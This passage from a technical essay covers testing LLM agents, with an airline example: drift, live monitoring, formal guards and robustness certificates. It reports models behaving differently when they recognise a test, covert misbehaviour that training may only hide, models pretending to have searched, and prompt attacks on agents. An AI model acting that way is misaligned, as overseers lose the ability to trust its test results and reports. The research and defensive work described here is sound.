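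Properties can preserve faults in the same way if a tool derives them from a program's current behaviour, as Bauer and colleagues' EvoSuite-PBT does. Suppose a bank's program wrongly stops customers from withdrawing their whole balance. The tool would write the property that a withdrawal equal to the balance must fail, and check it on many inputs. Correcting the program would then make the test fail. A property taken from the bank's written rules would have exposed the fault from the beginning, so the source of an expected result matters more than how many inputs it covers.

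Yi and colleagues measured how often tests written from faulty outputs block later repairs. They recorded wrong outputs of 60 skills as correct, let the system write tests from them, and then proposed the right fix. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes, and in 9% of cases the repair process changed the fixed skill back to its faulty behaviour. The researchers then added a rule that removes a test of the final answer when a new version of the skill fails it but agrees with a trusted answer from elsewhere. This reduced the blocked fixes to 8%, while the share of harmful edits that got through rose only from 11% to 12%. The rule works only when a trusted answer is available and correct.

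Tests that require exactly the same answer as before cause problems even when the saved answer is correct. They led the system to reject 33% of proposed edits, compared with 14% when the tests accepted any equivalent answer, and the agents became worse at new tasks as a result. Exact comparisons also gave poor protection, since skills that had passed them succeeded on 97% of the tested inputs but only 71% of reworded versions left out of the tests. Skills that had passed the full contracts succeeded on 96% and 90%, respectively.

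When a new result differs from the saved one, the tester should find out which is right before calling the change a regression. It helps to save a reason with each expected result, such as the policy clause that requires it, because without a reason the expected result only records what the system once did.

### What to keep and what to rewrite

A property that describes what the airline owes its customers, such as the ownership rule, still applies when the model, prompt or tools change. The code that checks it may need updating, because it reads specific database fields and tool calls.

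| Test material | New model | New prompt or policy | New version of a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner can have a booking changed | Keep | Keep | Update the fields that the check reads |
| Compensation of at most $100 per passenger | Keep | Update if the limit changes | Update the fields that the check reads |
| Every tool call has the right format | Keep | Keep | Rewrite from the new definition |
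| Rewording a request leads to the same database | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Prepared replies that stand in for the model | Record again | Record again | Record again if the calls differ |
| Saved wording of the agent's messages | Replace with a rule about meaning | Replace with a rule about meaning | Check any message that quotes the tool |
| Error rates measured for a language-model judge | Measure again | Measure again | Measure again if the traces look different |

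Relations between two runs, such as those that LLMorph checks, need the least maintenance because they contain no expected answer, but their tolerances may need adjusting. If the old agent completed a cancellation 90% of the time and the new one completes it 99% of the time, the completion rates for two wordings of the request will differ much less by chance, and a threshold of 12 points would now miss real differences.

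Prepared replies are the easiest item to overlook, because tests that use them still pass. These replies came from the old model, so the tests don't exercise the code that has to handle new kinds of reply, such as a different form of confirmation request or two tool calls at once. The tester can record a few hundred conversations with the new model and add any kinds of reply that the old recordings lack.

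The judge's error rates need measuring again even if the judge hasn't changed. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of the old agent's acceptable conversations, but 8% of the new agent's because the new agent writes longer replies. False reports of violations will rise by more than half, even though the agent treats customers no differently. A person who reads 100 or 200 of the new agent's conversations can tell whether this is happening before anyone blames the update.

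## Testing when real inputs move away from the test inputs

An agent can start failing more often even though nobody has changed its model, prompt or tools, because customers have started asking for different things. Suppose the airline agent fails on 1% of simple requests, such as adding a bag, and on 20% of requests about partly flown trips. If partly flown trips make up 5% of requests, the overall failure rate is

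$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 20\% = 1.95\%.$$

Then storms close several airports for a week, and partly flown trips rise to 30% of requests. The agent handles each kind of request exactly as well as before, but its overall failure rate is now

$$0.70 \times 1\% + 0.30 \times 20\% = 6.7\%.$$

At 10,000 conversations a day, that means 670 failures instead of 195. A fixed suite with the old mix would still show a failure rate of about 1.95%, because it sends the same requests to the same agent.

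A generator can also become outdated. If its author set it to produce partly flown trips 5% of the time, it will keep doing so even if the real share changes. Running more conversations will only give a more precise estimate of the old rate. The generator will also never produce a kind of request that its author left out.

A tester who scores each kind of request separately can calculate the 6.7% without running new tests, by weighting the 1% and 20% failure rates by each kind's new share of requests. This works only if those rates stay the same.

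### How inputs drift

The storms changed only the mix of requests that the airline already knew about. Customers may also start making new kinds of requests that are missing from the test inputs, such as requests for pet seats after the airline begins selling them.

Sometimes the requests stay the same but the right answer changes. Suppose a new law entitles passengers to a refund when their flight is more than three hours late. Customers send the same messages as before and the agent still refuses their refunds, but the refusal is now wrong. A saved scenario that expects a refusal will keep passing. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) uses the standard terms "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between inputs and desired outputs.

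No single check reliably detects all of these changes:

| Check | Changed mix of known requests | New kind of request | Changed right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the old fixed suite | No | No | No |
| Running the old generator | No | No | No |
| Comparing live and test inputs | Yes | If the categories separate it from other requests | No |
| Checking invariants on live traces | If the growing kind breaks a rule more often | If the agent breaks a rule | Only after somebody updates the rule |
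| Rewording live requests and comparing the results | If the agent is less consistent on the growing kind | If the agent is inconsistent on it | No |
| Labelling a random sample of live conversations | If the failure rate changes enough | If the sample contains it | If the labellers apply the new rule |

### Harder inputs of the same kind

Inputs can also become harder without any visible change in their categories. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues showed this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), using ImageNet, a collection of photographs used to test programs that name the object in a picture. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the same website and a similar period, and had people label them under the original instructions. The programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, and the best program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10,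 a collection of much smaller images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues divided the increase in errors into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a program's error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error rates on the larger populations from which those sets came. Then

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{different inputs}} + \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{chance}}.$$

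With 10,000 images, chance could explain only about one point of the drop. The newer and more accurate programs generally lost less, although tuning to the old test, which developers had reused for years, should have hurt the newest ones most. That left the difference in inputs as the main cause. Keeping only the easiest of the new images reproduced the original scores almost exactly.

The airline's calculation could fail in the same way. During a storm, customers with partly flown trips may write hurried messages from an airport queue, and the agent may fail on 30% of them instead of 20%. The overall failure rate would then be 9.7%, and reweighting the old scores would underestimate it.

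The ranking of the image programs barely changed on the new photographs. An old test set can therefore still help a developer choose between two systems, even when it overstates how well both perform. This may not work when the systems have nearly equal scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one image model that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With that much variation on the pixelated images, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart, and scores on the standard test did not reliably predict which copies would do best.

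The effect depended on how the images had changed. On brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease, and the copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. If a clinic bought a new camera, two models with equal test scores could stop performing equally well.

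### Comparing live inputs with test inputs

A tester can detect a change in the mix of requests by sorting live and test requests into the same categories and comparing each category's share. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that does this for an assistant that creates and edits documents. Privacy rules prevent the engineers from reading users' requests, so a language model inside the protected system labels each request by features such as intent, formality and desired length. Other labels, such as the request's own length, need no model. There are 21 labels in total, and only the labels leave the protected system.

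For each feature, the system calculates the Jensen–Shannon distance $d$ between the live and test shares. This distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. The system then shuffles the test shares among the categories many times, calculates the average distance $\bar{d}$ after shuffling, and gives the feature a score of

$$a = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{\bar{d}}\right).$$

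A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the test set is no closer to live use than a random shuffle would be. For the airline's two kinds of request, a test mix of 95/5 and a live mix of 70/30 give $d = 0.292$ and $\bar{d} = 0.450$, so the score is 0.35. Levit and colleagues call scores below one-third bad and scores of at least two-thirds good. The airline's score is therefore just above the "bad" range, even though the change in its request mix more than tripled the failure rate.

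The score would be the same if the agent failed on 1% of both kinds of request, even though the new mix would then cause no extra failures. A drift alarm is a reason to test the agent on the new mix, but it is not evidence that the agent is making more mistakes.

The comparison also depends on the categories. If the airline counts requests for pet seats as ordinary bookings, each category's share of requests may hardly change. A growing share of requests that fit no category is a useful warning, and Microsoft's system has a label for such requests. But no set of categories is likely to capture every difference that makes a request harder, as the ImageNet experiment showed.

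Levit and colleagues also use the labels to update the test inputs. Every week, their system generates synthetic requests that match the label shares in live traffic. It accounts for which labels occur together, because choosing each label independently would produce unrealistic combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone. They report an overall score of about 0.9 against live traffic, so the synthetic requests resemble real ones on the 21 features. This does not show that the assistant fails equally often on both.

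The airline could similarly set its generator to the live mix of inputs to estimate the failure rate. It should keep a separate generator for finding violations, because real customers may very rarely try to cancel a stranger's booking.

### Checking live conversations

The airline can check many of its properties on live traces as well as generated ones, because a property needs no expected answer for each input. Every night, a program could search the day's conversations for changes to bookings that the logged-in customer did not own.

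*Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) reports trials of such checks on earlier kinds of learned system. One check raised an alarm when a car briefly vanished from a video and then reappeared, and another when a heart monitor's diagnosis switched back and forth within 30 seconds. Each of the six checks took at most 60 lines of code. In a random sample of 50 alarms from each check, 88% to 100% involved a real error by the model. The model had been highly confident in some of these errors, so a monitor that flagged only uncertain answers would have missed them.

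These percentages describe only the alarms, not errors that raised none. A car the model misses in every frame never flickers, so the first check can't detect it. Similarly, the ownership check passes when the agent wrongly refuses to cancel Chen Jackson's own trip. It also finds an unauthorised cancellation only after the booking has changed.

Metamorphic relations can find some of the wrong refusals. The tester rewords a live request, runs both versions on a copy of the database so that no real booking changes, and checks that the agent makes the same decision on both. But an agent that ignores the new refund law will refuse both versions, so the check will pass even though both refusals are wrong.

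Terragni recommends tracking the failure rate of such relations over time, since some false alarms are unavoidable. In his group's tests of language models, an average of 18% of comparisons failed, and 38% of the failures they checked by hand were false alarms. If that rate held for all the failures, about seven in every 100 comparisons would fail without a fault in the model. A single day's rate is therefore hard to interpret, but a rise from 18% to 25% would be worth investigating. The cause may still be harmless. For example, if customers start using more abbreviations, the program that rewords their messages may reword them incorrectly more often.

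People have to label a random sample of live conversations to find out how often the agent fails. If the airline labels 300 conversations a week, it should expect about six failures a week before the storms and 20 during them. If it investigates whenever it finds 12 or more failures, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of normal weeks and detect the increase in about 98% of storm weeks. The sample is much less useful for rare requests. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns a pet seat, a sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including any. The airline can label extra conversations from unusual categories, as long as it gives them less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

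Labelling is slow, so some monitors add labels from a language model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests one such monitor on a small question-answering model. In the simulation, the questions became harder from step 200, and the true error rate passed the allowed limit at step 280. The new monitor raised its alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for an existing method. The extra labels shortened the delay by about 12%, but the model's error rate was still above the limit for about 220 steps before the alarm.

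There is little evidence about how well monitoring works in real use. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live production, while 24 evaluated it offline or under controlled conditions and 45 gave no formal evaluation. For systems that generate text, most of the evidence came from industry publications and vendors' claims.

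### Refreshing the suite from real use

When live checks or labels reveal a new failure, the tester can add the conversation to the fixed suite, as with a customer complaint, and set the expected result according to the current policy. But as these cases accumulate, past failures make up more of the suite, and its pass rate becomes a poorer measure of how well the agent serves the airline's ordinary customers.

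OpenAI's Challenging Prompts is a suite of this kind, made of real prompts that had led its models to misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared it with a random sample of recent conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used a language model to grade the reply for misbehaviour. After the model's release, they applied the same graders to live conversations with it.

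The comparison included 13 cases in which the rate of a type of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). With only 13 cases, this gap could be due to chance. Even if Challenging Prompts was never right where the replay was wrong, a five-case gap would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

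Replaying conversations compared less favourably with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate on 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate on eight of the 11 types whose rate really changed, but a developer cannot know in advance which rates will change.

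Williams and colleagues also measured how much of the error came from drift in the conversations. They ran GPT-5.4 in the same test environment on conversations from its own deployment and on older ones from GPT-5.2's. They estimated that if the test environment had matched live use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Most of the larger errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. For example, the models sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

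For the typical type of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Changes to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation, but Williams and colleagues suggest testing with the most recent conversations.

Much older conversations still have some value. The researchers repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast differed from the true rate by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In a separate analysis that included more models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for six types of agent-related misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. A few extreme errors probably account for much of that figure, since the average error across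 all types of misaligned behaviour was only a factor of 3.6. Even so, short chats from 2023 are a poor substitute for current conversations with an agent like the airline's.

These experiments compare sources of inputs and include no property-based tests. To find out whether fixed scenarios or property checks hold up better under drift, researchers would need to run both on the same system before and after its inputs change, with equal numbers of runs and equally good oracles. Without such a comparison, the main argument for checking properties on live traces is that the inputs are always current.

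### When a model recognises a test

Test results can also differ from real use because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. According to OpenAI, this has already affected the results of tests of models' behaviour. A model may follow the rules more carefully because it infers that someone will check, or less carefully because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

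Models are now fairly good at recognising tests when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. It measured how often each model rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 50%, and the models scored from 76% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 89% (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model did best within each of the three companies' model families, so later models may do better.

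These figures measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, which it may not do unprompted. They also depend on which records the researchers choose. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so changing the source of the real conversations can change how the models rank.

A model's output doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open models and found a pattern in each that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on an honesty test showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested. The internal pattern may partly reflect differences in style between chats and test questions,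 and it hardly predicted which outputs would mention a test. Testers therefore can't treat either measure as proof of what a model has noticed.

Improvements in test results are harder to interpret when a model can recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may appear only when a model classifies its input as a test. The paper recommends limiting safety claims to the conditions that the tests covered. If the airline agent makes no unauthorised change in 3,000 generated conversations, the upper bound of 0.1% applies to real customers only if the agent behaves the same way with them as with simulated ones.

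Generating more scenarios doesn't solve this problem, because a thousand scenarios can all contain the same clue that they are tests. In the airline benchmark, for example, the date is always 15 May 2024. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, often because of obvious features such as exam-style questions. It gave the same label to 5.4% of live conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones.

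Including material from real use can make generated scenarios more realistic. Anthropic gives its automated testing agent a collection of real system prompts and tool definitions for this purpose. Williams and colleagues simulated a coding agent's tools and asked GPT-5.4 which of two records was real. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated record as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the same as chance, when the simulator could also use the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

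A test scenario can give inaccurate results even when the model can't recognise it as a test. GPT-5.2 labelled replayed and live conversations as tests at almost the same rate, but the replay method still underestimated GPT-5.4's misuse of the browser by a factor of 21.

Checks on live traces avoid most of these difficulties because the customers are real. But models sometimes treat real use as a test, and Anthropic reports that Claude models often do this when a situation is harmful. An agent may therefore handle a real thief's request as if it were a test with no real consequences, and the traces will record that behavior.

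## Making a property hold for every input

However many conversations a tester samples, an agent that behaves differently with real customers can still break the ownership rule. The airline can avoid relying on the model by putting an ownership check into the code of the cancellation tool:

```
def cancel_reservation(reservation_id, session):
    booking = database[reservation_id]
    if booking.user_id != session.user_id:
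        return "Error: this booking belongs to another customer"
    booking.status = "cancelled"
```

The language model supplies the reservation code, and the airline's login system supplies the session. If the booking belongs to the logged-in customer, cancelling it doesn't break the ownership rule. If it belongs to anyone else, the function returns an error before it reaches the last line. These two cases cover every call that any model could make, so no message can make the agent cancel another customer's booking through this tool. The argument doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the mix of customers, so it still holds when any of them changes.

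A tester can also try every combination. The benchmark's 500 users and 2,000 reservations form a million pairs, which take about 17 minutes to test at a millisecond per call. The ownership check should accept 2,000 pairs and reject the other 998,000. If it does, the test proves that the rule holds for this one database.

### Conditions for the guarantee

Every way of accessing the bookings has to go through the check. A check in the cancellation tool alone would not have stopped the agent that AgenTest caught adding a bag to another customer's reservation. In $\tau^2$-bench, every tool call already goes through a single function, so *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* could add its check by changing one method.

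Agents that can run scripts or system commands have many more ways to perform a forbidden action. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system and compares this with three methods that examine each tool call. Those methods detected 34% to 40% of violations, and almost none when the forbidden action happened inside a program started by a harmless-looking command. *ActPlane* detected 77%, so it still missed nearly a quarter.

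The identity data must also be correct. If the model supplied the user id, customer mia_li_3668 could persuade it to supply another customer's id, such as chen_jackson_3290, so the tool must take the id from the login system. In the benchmark, customers identify themselves by typing a user id into the chat, which would not stop a thief who had seen someone else's id.

Finally, the rule has to match what the airline wants. If the airline wants to let passengers such as Fatima Martin cancel trips booked through someone else's account, the code above wrongly refuses them, and a proof that it compares two ids correctly would not reveal the mistake.

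### Proving that the check follows the policy

Comparing two ids is easy to get right, but rules about confirmation and the order of events are harder. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote such rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Their policies for the three $\tau^2$-bench domains contain 45 rules for 43 tools. The guard refuses a tool call unless a rule permits it, the call meets every requirement, and no necessary data is missing. Sankar and colleagues proved that the guard allows a call only if it satisfies the formal policy.

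The guard ties each confirmation to one action, its exact details and the current state of the database, and accepts it only once. Confirming an extra bag therefore can't authorise a cancellation.

Five small and mid-sized Qwen models then attempted the 278 benchmark tasks. Without the guard, they made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs, compared with none when the guard was on. The guard's design guarantees that it blocks these calls, so the experiment is more informative about how the guard affects task completion. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 68.9% when it simply refused forbidden calls. When the guard also told the agent which rule a call had broken, they completed 70.9%, and the difference from the rate without the guard was small enough to be chance.

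The guard stopped 1,702 calls, but this number greatly overstates the harm it prevented. Of these calls, 551 were invalid, nearly always because a telecoms agent had tried to operate the customer's own phone. Agents also often repeated a refused call. Two of the rules are stricter than the benchmark's policy, and 164 calls broke only those rules.

A guard can also keep a system safe by forbidding almost everything. Sankar and colleagues tested theirs on DTap, a collection of attacks that try to make agents do harm, and set it to let agents only read data. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecoms part, where legitimate tasks rarely require changing anything, it cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4% without making service worse for customers.

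### What a check on tools can't cover

The agent can still tell Chen Jackson that business-class tickets are never refundable, or that it has cancelled a trip when it hasn't, because these are ordinary messages that involve no tool call. In the DTap customer-service and travel tests, attacks whose harm lay in the reply's text still succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it. The airline can reduce this risk by having the cancellation tool send the customer a fixed message whenever a cancellation goes through. It can't do the same for every piece of advice the agent might give, and the check doesn't help customers the agent wrongly refuses.

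Rules that depend on the conversation are only partly enforceable. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* checks some airline rules by extracting the customer's stated reason for cancelling, so the result can be wrong if the extraction is wrong or the customer lies. Sankar and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover the step from conversation to recorded consent. In their $\tau^2$-bench experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen, and an audit found that it had recorded some confirmations incorrectly.

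### Proofs about a trained network

To guarantee what a learned component itself will do, someone has to prove a statement about the network. The most common such statement is local robustness. Let $c(x)$ be the class that a network assigns to an input $x$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$\forall x':\ \|x' - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ c(x') = c(x_0).$$

In words, the class stays the same as long as no single number in the input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If $\varepsilon$ is one level, each number can go up, go down or stay the same, which gives about $10^{1465}$ pictures. A proof can cover all of these pictures, which are too many to test individually.

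The statement holds for every input near $x_0$, but not beyond. A proof for one photograph of a dog doesn't cover another photograph, even of the same dog from a different angle, because most of the pixel values change by far more than one level. The proof also doesn't show that the predicted class is correct, since a network can be locally robust and still classify the dog as a cat. Such a proof is like a fixed scenario test that covers a small box of inputs instead of a single point.

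Most tools prove local robustness by bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and work out, layer by layer, the range that each later number can take. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2,$$

and chooses class A whenever $m$ is positive. Take the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0.5$, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Then $h_1$ is at least $0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3$ and $h_2$ is at most $1.1 - 0.4 = 0.7$, so $m$ is at least 0.6. The network chooses class A everywhere in the box.

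With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the same calculation gives $h_1 \ge 0.9$ and $h_2 \le 1.1$, so $m \ge -0.2$, which is too weak to prove the property. The true minimum of $m$ is 0.4. The bound is too low because it combines the smallest $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.7$, with the largest $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 1.3$. Splitting the range of $x_1$ at 1.0 and bounding $m$ separately on each half gives $m \ge 0.1$ in both, which completes the proof.

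The best tools also track how each number depends on the inputs, which makes the bounds tighter and reduces the splitting. Large networks can still need an enormous number of splits. The problem is NP-complete, as Zhou, Chavez and colleagues point out in *Clip-and-Verify*, so no known method is fast on every network.

### What verification tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, which included 3,618 problems. The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image. The developers of the second-place tool built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

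The same VGGNet16 problems appeared the year before, when the winning tool, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, proved the property for 17 of the 18 and found a counterexample for the other (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Some of these problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which makes them much easier than the network's size suggests.

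Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition includes two image transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. In 2025, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved 125 of 200 robustness statements about them, with a limit of 100 seconds per statement, and left the rest undecided. The designers had already removed the easiest problems. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 100,000 times as many parameters as either transformer.

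Networks with very few inputs allow broader guarantees. One set of 12 problems concerns networks with two to six inputs that check whether a control system is safe. The property must hold for every state within stated limits, not just near an example. In 2025, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved the property in six of the problems and refuted it in the other six. This works because a few numbers with known limits describe every input, which isn't true of a customer's message.

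One set of problems is closer to the airline's rule about rewording. Its designers took a sentence, such as a user's question about whether they are talking to a robot, and generated rewordings of it. A language model turned each rewording into a list of numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The tools had to prove that a small classifier with 4,000 parameters gave every point in the box the right label. In 2025, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and refuted it for 647. The proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rewordings outside the box. A refutation may not reveal a real fault, because the mislabeled point may not correspond to any sentence.

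The tools can be wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 problems with hidden counterexamples. Of the three tools that tried them, NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. The organisers also found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids much of the difficulty with size because it treats the network as a black box. It makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the most common class, and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability for any other class. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within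 the distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this guarantee is tight. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$,

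$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

The formula works because moving the input by a distance $r$ moves every noisy copy by $r$. This can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ by at most the same amount. At a distance of 1.16, the two classes could tie at 50% each.

A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. If the picture consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, an attacker limited to that radius could change one number from 0 to 1, or change all of them by 0.003, which is less than one brightness level. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of ImageNet photographs.

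The tester has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the certificate could be wrong by chance. As with the bound for a clean run of tests, 299 noisy copies that all get the same class show with 95% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99. Ten times as many copies, all with the same class, would raise that bound to 0.999 but the radius only to about 1.55. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so its user has to classify many noisy copies for every answer. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the computing time this takes as the method's main weakness.

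### Certificates for language models

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to text. It certifies when a system would still detect a harmful prompt after an attacker changes a limited number of words or adds a suffix. The experiments used a million samples for each of 50 prompts and took about two weeks in total on eight GPUs. The certificates assume no distribution of prompts, but they cover only limited changes to those 50 prompts. Each certificate has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong could be as high as 39%.

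Other certificates concern average behavior over prompts drawn from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (2025) gives the example of certifying that a system responds safely to at least 99% of prompts from a distribution designed to elicit harm. The tester draws prompts independently from that distribution, counts the safe responses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, which extends the bound for clean runs to runs with some failures. The certificate applies only to the distribution the tester sampled.

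For each prompt, *BEAVER* (2025) calculates guaranteed limits on the probability of an unwanted output, without sampling any replies. It then draws 300 prompts per task from a distribution of adversarial contexts and uses the results to bound the share of risky prompts in that distribution. These bounds can show that a system is unsafe as well as that it is safe. For all five models tested, at least 42% of the contexts in the privacy task were risky, with 95% confidence.

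Rare harms are difficult for any method that samples outputs directly. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when a sample contains no harmful output, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero. The upper bound is still informative, but a tester who wants to show that the model is sometimes harmful may need a very large sample.

Language-model judges can have certificates too. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds a judge's average error on a distribution of prompts and responses, which may include adversarial prompts and long conversations. The bound holds only while the model that writes the responses, its settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. The airline has to recalculate the bound if it edits its policy document or its customers start asking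 about pet seats.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows that a certified error limit can fail when the distribution changes. Its method lets a model answer only when its stated confidence exceeds a threshold, and certifies thresholds that keep the error rate below a limit. With a limit of 20%, only three combinations of model and question set qualified, and with a limit of 10%, none did. The researchers then applied thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, to TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models certified on ARC, answered 30.8% of the new questions wrongly.

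### The case for wider guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that developers should have to provide much stronger guarantees for powerful AI systems and, above some level of risk or capability, show that a system is safe. The reason given is that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as important to safety. The proposed approach combines a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model.

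The airline's ownership check has the same three parts on a small scale. The database is the model of the world, the ownership rule is the specification, and the two-case argument about the code is the proof. The check works so well because a booking exists only as a record in the airline's computers, so the model can't differ from the thing it models.

Critics reply that this is rarely true of the harms people worry about most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of Hypothesis, says that proposals requiring specifications in biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Even with complete scientific rules, a proof about a real event would also need accurate data about its starting conditions. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software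 but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety, partly because systems restricted to what people can prove would not be competitive.

Both sides have a point, but about different properties. The airline can prove that its agent never changes a stranger's booking, because the rule and everything it refers to are in the database. But nobody can yet define "never misleads a customer" in a form a computer can check.

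### Machine-written proofs

Supporters of wider guarantees expected AI to greatly reduce the work of writing proofs, and for software it has. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, translate cryptographic code already in use into Lean, and AI provers supply the proofs of correctness. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) describes AI agents that study existing software, write the specifications and prove them with almost no human work. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

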